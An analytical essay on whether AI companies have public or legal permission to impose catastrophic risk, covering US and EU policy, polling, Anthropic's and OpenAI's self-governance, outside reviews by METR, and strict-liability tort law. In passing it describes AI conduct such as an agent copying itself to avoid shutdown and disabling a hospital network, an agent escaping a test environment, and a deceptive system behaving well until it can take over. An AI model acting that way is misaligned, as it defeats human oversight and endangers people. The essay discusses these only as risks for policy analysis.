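Unlike Locke's traveller, the US administration has stated its position. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that Trump has opposed slowing AI down because he fears that China would gain an advantage. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Trump's vice president prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. An AI executive could fairly say that the elected president wants the company to carry on.

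A government can want an industry to grow without accepting a stated chance that it kills everyone. A patient who signs a consent form believing an operation is harmless hasn't agreed to a 10% risk of death. No US official has given the public a probability of catastrophe and said the risk is worth taking. A president can also give or withdraw encouragement easily, and Congress hasn't turned that encouragement into law.

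The Trump administration's main achievement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

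It came without dates. The companies and the president's AI task force agreed on those in December, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire the auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no stated deadline for finishing their work.

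Outside auditors could well find problems that a company has missed. But the accord hardly counts as permission to impose risk, because it doesn't limit how much risk a company may impose. A company could learn from its auditor that its next model has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe and still release it without breaking any rule in the accord.

The June order was voluntary in the same way. CGTN (2026) reports that the order also told agencies to set up a clearing house for software vulnerabilities "in voluntary collaboration" with industry. President Biden's 2023 order had at least required companies to share safety test results with the government, but Trump cancelled it on his first day back in office.

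The European Union has gone further. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", test their models adversarially, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported that month. The rules for the most capable models stayed in force.

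*Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, by three law professors in Hong Kong, argues that the EU's AI Act doesn't directly confront extinction. That is true of the Act's text, but a code of practice from July 2025, which most of the big developers signed, lists loss of control among the risks they must assess. Under the code, each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and proceeds if its model meets them. So the EU puts conditions on development, and officials can challenge a company's reasoning, but no public body has said what chance of catastrophe Europeans will bear. The Act is also aimed at models that companies offer in Europe, so a developer that used a dangerous model only internally in California might escape it altogether.

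California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, is now similar. Both laws require disclosure but let developers decide how much risk to take. Disclosure makes it easier for people to object to a developer's plans, but requiring developers to describe a danger doesn't give them permission to create it.

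By contrast, the rules for airliners and nuclear reactors include a number that a public body chose. No government has given frontier developers one.

### What people tell pollsters

If the public had tacitly accepted the present course, we would expect most people to say they were content with it. In the autumn of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, polled 2,000 US adults. 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or that nobody should ever develop it, while 5% supported the status quo of fast development with little regulation. An advocacy group has a reason to ask questions that produce such answers, and the 64% combines people who want a delay with people who want a permanent ban.

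| Pollster | Date and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Sept.–Oct. 2025, 2,000 US adults | Whether and when to develop superhuman AI | 64% not until proven safe, or never; 5% for the status quo |
| AP-NORC, reported by Labow | 24–28 Sept. 2026, 2,140 US adults | Pace of AI development in the US | 64% too fast; 27% about right; 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 Sept. 2026, US adults | What US AI companies should do | 30% stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated; 47% slow down |
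| Quinnipiac University Poll | Same poll | Require companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows AI | 86% support; 9% oppose |

The two 64% figures match by coincidence, since one is about superhuman AI and the other is about the speed of AI in general. Still, the later polls are consistent with the institute's. Only a minority of people think AI is moving at about the right pace, and almost nobody wants it to move faster. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, describes an October study in which over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI at all.

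These answers count against the claim of tacit consent, but they don't amount to a demand for a ban. Only 30% in the Quinnipiac poll wanted to stop AI development, even temporarily, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that Americans want to slow it but not stop it. Most Americans seem willing to let development continue on conditions, and independent safety standards are the condition they support most clearly. When asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

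A defender can reply that stating an opinion takes little effort, and that if voters cared enough about AI they would have made politicians act. This is a reason to doubt how strongly people object, but it isn't evidence that they agreed. AP-NORC found that about eight in ten adults consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, though a poll can't show what they would give up for it.

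### Who wrote the permission?

A guardian's permission for a drug company to test a product on a child in her care counts for much less if the company paid her or drafted the consent form. Any consent governments give to AI risk likewise counts for less, because AI companies have spent heavily to influence the governments that are supposed to judge them independently.

Elon Musk, who signed the accord for xAI, spent more than $250 million helping to elect Trump in 2024. Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, gave $25 million with his wife to a pro-Trump political fund in 2025. Brockman also backs Leading the Future, a fund that launched that year with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict state AI laws. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group to help candidates who favour safeguards. These donations don't show that anyone bought the accord, and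 Anthropic signed the same text despite clashing repeatedly with the administration. But when a government takes this much money from the people asking for its permission, that permission is weak evidence of what the public would allow.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to work out safety standards among themselves. Locke would have objected. He held that a legislature can't hand its power to make laws to anyone else, because the people lent that power only to the legislature.

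Anthropic's record shows how hard it is to judge a company that asks for regulation. In June 2026 Amodei called for binding rules on frontier developers. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not have required evaluators to hold a licence, would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

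The court provision matters most for the question of permission. A drug company has to prove that its drug is safe and effective before selling it, but under the leaked bill, a developer could release a model unless officials proved in court that the danger was "imminent". The bill would have been binding, as Amodei asked, but mostly on the government. Imminence is hard to prove when nobody knows how to measure the danger. Someone who agreed with Christiano that the chance of losing control is 15% over three years might be unable to persuade a judge that the danger was imminent.

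Critics have long suspected that companies ask for rules so that they can write them. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that an industry generally acquires its regulation and designs it mainly for its own benefit. The libertarian magazine *Reason* and the antitrust writer Matt Stoller, who usually disagree about regulation, have both raised this objection against AI companies. A large company can afford lawyers and auditors whose fees would ruin a small one, so a strict rule may protect the large company from competitors. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

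Amodei replied that month that Anthropic had supported California's law, which exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. This is a good answer to the charge of crushing start-ups, but it doesn't address the complaint that the leaked bill would be too easy on Anthropic. The same clause can hardly do both, so it helps to ask what each rule would make its author do differently. A requirement to publish a safety framework changes little for Anthropic, which already had one. A regulator with the power to block its next model could restrict it a great deal, and the leaked bill kept that power narrow.

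Even so, a law that Anthropic helped to draft would be better evidence of public permission than the accord. Members of Congress could amend it in the open, vote it down or repeal it later. They could also choose a much stricter bill, such as the one from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar.

### Consent for people in other countries

A perfectly independent American government would still speak for only about 4% of the people at risk. In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, crossed the border and damaged farms in Washington State. The smelter operated lawfully in Canada, but Canada couldn't consent to the damage on behalf of American farmers. An international tribunal held in 1941 that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, and Canada had to pay.

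The tribunal was ruling on damage that had already happened, and it required clear and convincing evidence. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* tries to extend states' duties to a danger nobody can yet prove. It relies on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying measures against serious or irreversible harm. The professors maintain that this has become a general principle of international law. They combine it with the right to life in human rights treaties, which requires governments to protect people as well as refrain from killing them. They conclude that states are already obliged to regulate AI to guard against the risk of extinction.

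The first step is the weakest because, as the article acknowledges, international lawyers disagree about what the precautionary principle requires and whether it binds every state. The second step has better support. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee said that governments must make sure companies on their territory respect the right to life of people abroad, where the effects are direct and reasonably foreseeable. But the committee's views aren't binding, and the United States has long denied that the treaty the committee oversees protects people outside US territory.

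Less controversial support comes from the UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, which in 2001 adopted articles on preventing cross-border harm from hazardous activities. The articles expressly cover activities with "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm", so a government couldn't dismiss the danger from AI just by calling it unlikely. They are also non-binding, and the commission wrote them for activities with physical consequences, like dams and chemical plants. Under the articles, the host state must require its own authorization before the activity begins and must consult the states likely to be affected, so merely declining to stop a company wouldn't be enough. The United States requires no such authorization before a company trains a frontier model.

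If a Chinese company, rather than an American one, were training a system that its own safety staff gave a 10% chance of killing everyone, most Americans would probably say that the Chinese government could not consent to that risk on their behalf.

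## Can a company's own rules and governance make the risk legitimate?

Frontier developers lack public permission, but they can point to the limits they have put on themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules for handling dangerous models, and each has given some control to a body that is supposed to serve humanity rather than investors. A defender could argue that a company under such limits no longer decides alone how much danger everyone faces.

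Political theory offers ways to test that claim. Although a company isn't a government, one that raises everyone's chance of dying has a power over them that few governments have. Locke thought people need a government largely because they judge badly in their own cases, so whoever decides how much risk is acceptable shouldn't profit from the answer. John Rawls held that people with political power must justify it with reasons that everyone subject to it could reasonably accept. Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that people are at someone's mercy unless they can contest that person's decisions. Karl Popper thought the most important question about any political system is how people can remove bad rulers without bloodshed.

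### Rules a company writes for itself

Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), lists abilities that would make a model more dangerous, such as replacing the rare specialists needed to design a new biological weapon, and describes what the company plans to do about each. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a risk report explaining whether its models' benefits justify their risks. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, decide whether to go ahead, and then inform the board. The same two people propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them.

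The process is stricter if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks its rivals already impose. The report must then be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with some power over the company. This rule is sensible because "others would do it anyway" is the excuse a company is most tempted to abuse. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the reports also let Anthropic signal that the industry's total risk is unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed. That would be admirably candid, but Anthropic would be admitting that it helps impose a risk it considers unacceptable.

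Under the framework OpenAI published in April 2025, the chief executive or someone he chooses makes the final decision about safeguards, and the board can reverse it. That version also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic loosened its main promise in February 2026. It had committed to reducing its models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. It now publishes recommendations for the whole industry and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to delay a highly capable model until the model is safe enough, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or strong evidence that all its close competitors have contained the risk. Anthropic argues that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. It also says this situation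 "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before facing the problem it feared.

Some of the later changes were improvements:

| Date in 2026 | Change to Anthropic's policy | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Drops the promise to reduce risk whatever rivals do | Looser |
| 24 February | Requires regular public risk reports and safety goals | Tighter |
| 2 April | Specifies that AI must double the pace of progress, not just researchers' productivity, to meet the research threshold | Clearer, but harder to meet |
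| 29 April | Lets the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tighter |
| 8 July | Excludes cases where AI only makes up for a slowdown from other causes | Looser |
| 8 July | Guarantees the full risk report to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff | Looser |
| 8 July | Requires Anthropic to disclose that it has made redactions | Tighter |

A legislature can loosen a law too, but it has to do so in public, and its members can lose their seats for it. Anthropic publishes and explains changes to its rules, which is more than it has to do, but nobody outside the company can vote against them.

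### The Trust and the Foundation

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 and gave it the power to choose a growing share of the board, eventually a majority. The trustees can't have a financial stake in Anthropic. The company chose the first five, and trustees choose their successors. As Anthropic described the Trust at the time, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic briefs the trustees regularly on its models and their risks. It has to consult them about changes to its safety policy but doesn't need their approval.

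The trustees are therefore better placed than the chief executive to judge fairly, unless the stockholders take their powers away. But nobody outside Anthropic chose them or can dismiss them, and they have said little publicly about how they use their powers. They also come from a small group of people. Christiano, one of the original five trustees, now sits on the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. He is very well qualified for both jobs, but the people he might protect had no part in choosing him for either.

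The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors and can remove them. The Foundation's board chooses its own new members. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions. On questions of safety, OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission of benefiting humanity, not investors' interests. A safety committee of the Foundation can stop a release even if OpenAI's framework would allow it. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making major changes to its governance.

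These powers are in some ways stronger than the Trust's. The attorneys general are elected and can go to court, and California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. But their voters make up about half a percent of the people at risk. The Foundation is less independent than its mission suggests. It owns about a quarter of OpenAI, so it gains financially when the company does well, and at the time of the reorganisation almost all its directors also sat on the company's board.

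### What outside reviewers found

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues in numbered claims that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and includes Claude's review of the argument. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) lists some of the report's admissions, including that Anthropic had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and that agents with access to sensitive resources had operated without monitoring.

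METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed parts of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models had been low in July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

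A model that is safe only because it is weak will not stay safe as it improves. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's agreement in October is therefore only mildly reassuring, and it is little evidence about the safety of the models Anthropic will build next.

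Outside reviewers can also improve a company's reasoning. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the danger from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It is encouraging that four competitors let the same outsider study them.

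But the companies still set the terms of external review. Under the policy, Anthropic selects its reviewers, with the Trust's approval, who can criticise a decision but not block it. The October review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, though it redacted nothing. METR had much more access for the November assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up. That could well be true, and publishing the evidence might then make the race worse, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR on conclusions they can't check.

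The embedded evaluators that Amodei promised in September may give outsiders a better view of the company. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, they will come from several organisations, report incidents and track figures such as the share of the company's research done by AI. The auditors that companies promised under the White House Accord could add another check.

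### A threshold of 2 and an estimate of 1.97

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. One way to meet it is for AI to double the pace of progress. In August Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated from the private version of the report that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97.

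METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they hadn't. Anthropic had revised the threshold on 8 July. The revision may have been reasonable, since Anthropic says the idea is hard to define, and it helped the company only briefly. But Anthropic wrote the rule, measured itself against it and decided how much of the evidence the public could see. Each of those powers matters because the result, 1.97, was so close to the limit of 2.

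Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus on 10 November that it had met the threshold, but Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic did not say in the prospectus which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. In an earlier draft, it had warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and in a draft on 2 November it added that this had already occurred.

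Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop anything. The policy calls for ambitious security research, more alignment testing, and comprehensive records of critical AI development, which AI searches for dangerous behaviour by people or models. Stricter duties apply to a model that has itself crossed the threshold. The day before the filing, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed it, but called this assessment uncertain.

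Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications and would publish more. The Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December, and the page still listed the July version as current.

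So far, Anthropic's threshold has worked as a warning that isn't tied to an automatic response. Such a warning is still useful because somebody may notice it and act, but the policy leaves Anthropic to decide what to do next.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees are often the only people who know enough to contest a safety decision. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported OpenAI's statement that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

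The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company has to protect some secrets, including ones that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and a safety researcher can mishandle them. But OpenAI was a party to the dispute and still investigated it, decided it and imposed the penalty. Even if it judged correctly, a colleague who wants to warn an outside evaluator now has reason to hesitate. California's AI law protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to certain people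 inside the company, but it doesn't mention outside evaluators.

Anthropic's policy has some useful protections on paper. The company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns publicly, and it lets them report violations anonymously. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

### How the arrangements score

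| Arrangement | Independent of those who profit | Gives reasons to those at risk | Lets them contest decisions | Lets them remove decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | No | Yes, in general terms | No, though employees can complain | No |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Mostly, but stockholders can change it | Rarely | No | No |
| OpenAI Foundation | Partly, since it owns about a quarter of OpenAI | Rarely | Only through two attorneys general | No |
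| Published risk reports | No | Yes, with redactions | No | No |
| Outside reviewers | Mostly, but the company controls their access | Yes, with redactions | Partly, since reviewers can object but not block | No |

Companies could improve many of these scores by themselves, for example by guaranteeing reviewers the right to publish. But the last column measures whether the people at risk can remove whoever decides. A company could give them that power only by giving up control to the public, and then it would no longer be governing itself.

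### The case for self-governance

Developers know things about their models that nobody else does. METR needed extensive non-public data just to judge whether Anthropic's research was speeding up. Developers can also act quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, whereas the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published draft safety goals for reactors in 1982 and adopted the final ones in 1986. Anthropic's threshold also covers acceleration that the company expects. This is sensible because benchmark scores show faster research only after it has happened, so a regulator that relied on published benchmarks would learn of the danger later.

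No regulator in the United States is ready to take over, so for now the alternative to self-governance may be no governance. Amodei argues that companies also help society oversee them when they publish careful analyses of risk. He writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead to follow its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. This is a serious promise, but Anthropic itself would judge whether that condition had been met.

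Industries have sometimes policed themselves well. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experts to inspect its members' plants. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees credits it with making reactors much safer. He also argues that it succeeded partly because a government regulator backed it and could shut a plant down.

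Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that the government authorize and oversee several private bodies, which would certify that AI developers meet a high standard of care. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Ball thinks that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly and that competing bodies could try different methods.

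Ball's plan would be more legitimate than the present arrangement because a legislature would have to create it and could repeal it. It would also give independent experts a more secure position than a company's invitation does. But a developer could refuse to join and keep operating, and people harmed by a certified company's customers would lose one way of holding the company to account. Certifiers might also compete by being lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own securities. Ball's safeguards against this would need to be strong.

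Developers can claim one power without anyone's permission. Wang (2026) argues in *Final Authority in AI Governance* that the maker of a model may deserve an emergency veto over a catastrophic release, because it may see the danger before anyone else. Wang denies that this entitles the maker to decide what its business customers do with AI in their ordinary work, and would leave those decisions to the organisations that bear the consequences.

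The same reasoning applies to the risk of extinction, though Wang doesn't take it that far. A pilot who thinks an engine is failing may cancel the flight without asking the passengers, but he may not take off against their wishes because he thinks the engine will probably hold. Refusing to release a model imposes no new danger on anybody, so it needs much less authority than releasing it. If the people who bear the consequences should decide, then everyone should have a say in whether to accept a risk of extinction.

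### Why a better board wouldn't be enough

In *AGI and Democracy* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alex Pascal object to corporate governance in general. They argue that a board of directors "simply cannot adequately represent" the people whose lives advanced AI would transform. Like the journalist Garrison Lovely, they think that a company that consults the public still controls the agenda, and that the public should decide whether to build such systems at all. They also want any private research to have a well-funded public counterpart.

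A company can't give the people it puts at risk real representation by appointing one of them to its board. If Anthropic appointed a Malawian farmer, she might ask excellent questions, but the company would have chosen her, and other farmers in Malawi couldn't replace her if she stopped speaking for them.

Lazar and Pascal also think that once investors have put tens of billions of dollars into a company, the money will determine its agenda whatever its legal structure. Their example is OpenAI, whose nonprofit board removed Altman as chief executive in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Investors pressed for his return, and nearly all the employees threatened to leave. He was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. One crisis doesn't prove that investors always prevail, and the employees may sincerely have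 thought the board was wrong. But it does show that a board's power to dismiss the chief executive is of little use if the company can't function after the board uses it.

Khlaaf and Myers West point out that the safety limits for American reactors came out of public deliberation, whereas AI companies choose their own. Anthropic's policy recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety, but it gives no numerical limit. In Anthropic's own case, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the argument is strong enough.

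Khlaaf and Myers West make nuclear regulation sound slightly more democratic than it was, since appointed commissioners adopted the safety goals. But an elected president had nominated those commissioners, they invited public comments on a draft, and they weren't selling reactors. Anthropic partly agrees that self-governance by AI companies lacks this kind of outside oversight. Its policy says the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all frontier developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate.

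Self-governance can make a developer's risk-taking more responsible. A company that publishes its reasoning and lets critics inspect it is more likely to notice a mistake than one that does neither, and people have less reason to resent it. But self-governance doesn't authorize the risk. Even if Anthropic gave its trustees complete and irrevocable control, it couldn't give them a right to endanger the public, because it never had that right.

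Universities in the United States have faced a smaller version of this problem. Their own committees review experiments on people, and federal rules require each committee to include at least one member from outside the institution. The committees prevent a good deal of harm, and it would be wrong for a researcher to avoid them. But even after a committee has carefully reviewed a dangerous experiment, the researcher ordinarily still needs the consent of each competent adult who takes part.

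## How would the law of dangerous activities, public nuisance and reckless endangerment classify the risk?

People who live near a dangerous business may never have consented to the risk, but they can ask a court for help. Under the ordinary rule of negligence, someone who causes an accident has to pay for the harm only if they were careless. Courts apply a stricter rule to especially dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, and can make someone pay even if they were careful. Courts can also order a business to stop endangering the public, and a prosecutor can charge someone who recklessly puts others in danger even if nobody gets hurt. Judges and legislators made these rules without extinction in mind, and no court seems to have decided whether any of them covers the training of frontier AI.

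### Dynamite, tigers and frontier models

In 1860 water from a new reservoir at a Lancashire mill broke through disused mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill's owner, John Rylands, had left building the reservoir to engineers and hadn't been careless himself, but in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) the House of Lords made him pay. It approved the rule that someone who brings onto his land a thing likely to do harm if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". This is strict liability, a duty to pay for harm even where the defendant took reasonable care.

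An AI agent that breaks out of a testing environment resembles Rylands's reservoir fairly closely. But an injured person in England couldn't use the rule to claim for the injury, because the House of Lords decided in 2003 that it protects only interests in land. American courts, however, have applied strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities that injure people. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that they should treat frontier AI development like blasting or keeping a tiger, so that developers would pay for the harm they cause however careful they were.

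American judges often rely on the Restatements, summaries of the common law that a body of judges, lawyers and professors publishes. Section 520 of the Second Restatement of Torts (1977) lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous:

- (a) whether it carries a high degree of risk to other people or their property;
- (b) how likely it is that the harm will be great;
- (c) whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk;
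- (d) how far the activity is from being a matter of common usage;
- (e) how inappropriate it is to the place where it happens;
- (f) how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

Extinction satisfies factor (b), since no harm is greater. Factor (a) seems to depend on the disputed probabilities, though the Restatement's commentary lowers the probability required when the potential harm is very great. Its example is a nuclear explosion, where even a fairly slight chance can make an activity abnormally dangerous. A judge who followed the commentary could find a probability far below Hubinger's 10% sufficient, though perhaps not a sceptic's one in a million.

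Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence would help a plaintiff a lot on factor (c). Nobody has yet explained what reasonable care, if any, would make superintelligence safe. A developer could reply that good engineering removes the risk, but it would then face a negligence claim instead, over whether it had used good engineering.

Factor (d), whether the activity is in common usage, is harder to apply. Cars kill far more people than dynamite does, but nearly everyone drives, so courts judge drivers by the ordinary rule of negligence. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, which favours strict liability. However, the commentary to the Third Restatement treats electricity lines as common because they run through the whole community, even if one company owns them all. A developer would say the same of AI, which more than a billion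 people use. That argument is reasonable for chatbots, but the worst danger comes from building the next, more capable system, which hardly anyone does.

Factor (e) normally helps a defendant who chose a remote site, because blasting in a desert endangers fewer people than blasting in a city. But a risk of extinction endangers everyone wherever the activity takes place, so either every site is inappropriate or the factor doesn't help classify this risk.

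Under factor (f), a judge would have to weigh cures for diseases against the chance of killing everyone, and decide who belongs to the community. The commentary suggests that a cement works may escape strict liability in a town that depends on it economically. People in San Francisco might make a similar argument for AI, but a farmer in Malawi isn't part of their city's economy.

The Third Restatement (2010), reprinted in part in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*, reduces the test to two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be a matter of common usage. This version is better for people suing AI developers because a developer can no longer rely on its product's value to the community.

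Great danger alone isn't enough for strict liability under the older test. In *New Meadows Holding Co. v. Washington Water Power Co*, a Washington State case about a gas explosion, a concurring judge, Pearson, wrote that a court may not impose strict liability on the basis of factors (a) and (b) alone. Judges also disagree about what the other factors mean. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Sykes, 2007) examines one such dispute, over a toxic chemical that leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. In 1990 the appeals court refused to hold the chemical's manufacturer strictly liable, partly because ordinary care with the tank car would have prevented the leak. If nobody knows what adequate care would be for superintelligence, that reasoning favours strict liability.

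Training frontier AI models has a reasonable chance of counting as abnormally dangerous, particularly under the Third Restatement. But strict liability only determines who pays after someone has been harmed, and nobody could sue after human extinction. The Third Restatement's rule also covers only physical harm. Incidents involving AI agents in 2026 were mostly computer break-ins, so the rule might not apply even to the worst of them.

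### Charging for the smaller accidents

Weil points out in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes after which compensation wouldn't be feasible. He therefore proposes a form of punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish and deter. When an AI system caused an accident small enough for a court to handle, the court would also make the developer pay for the much larger harm it had risked.

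Suppose a flaw in a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people, and a one-in-ten chance of first causing a lesser accident that reveals it. At $1 million a life, the expected harm from extinction is $8 billion. If a court awarded $80 billion in punitive damages after the lesser accident, the developer's expected damages before release would be a tenth of that, or $8 billion, matching the expected harm. A developer that anticipated this award would have a reason to fix the flaw, even though nobody could sue it for the extinction.

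The size of the award should depend on how much the precautions that would have prevented the accident would also reduce the risk of extinction. If an agent copies itself to avoid being shut down and disables a hospital's network in the process, those precautions might also prevent a takeover, so Weil would want a very large award. A chatbot that misreads a prescription may harm a patient just as much, but fixing it would do little to prevent extinction.

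A company would also need to be able to pay. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes a later version of the proposal, in which developers would have to buy more liability insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities grew. That would help with moderate risks, but no insurer could cover the $800 trillion that Soares calculates for a 10% risk of extinction.

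In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil says he is highly confident in his description of existing law but that his remedies are much more controversial. Existing law severely limits punitive damages. In 2003 the US Supreme Court struck down an award of $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. In the invented example, if the accident did $1 million of damage, the ratio of punitive damages to compensation would be 80,000 to one. The Court also ruled in 2007 that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people who aren't part of the lawsuit, and nearly all the people at risk from AI would be in that position. Legislators could change other parts of the law as Weil proposes, but they can't override the constitutional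 limits the Court has set.

Another objection is that companies would learn to prevent the accidents that cost them money without doing much to prevent a catastrophe. In a reply to a reader, Weil agreed that this was a potential problem and said it was why the formula should give so much weight to the connection between the accidents and the catastrophe. A court would find that connection hard to measure. And if a deceptive system behaved well until it could take over, there might be no earlier accident for which to punish the company.

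Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think tort law, which lets injured people sue for civil wrongs, should mostly fill gaps until legislators set up proper regulation. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with the core problem that developers create risks for other people. He has a point about accidents that would kill hundreds or thousands of people, since companies often know more than regulators about how to prevent them. His critics have the better argument about extinction, because the prospect of paying damages deters a company only if it expects someone to be alive to collect them.

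### What Congress did for nuclear power

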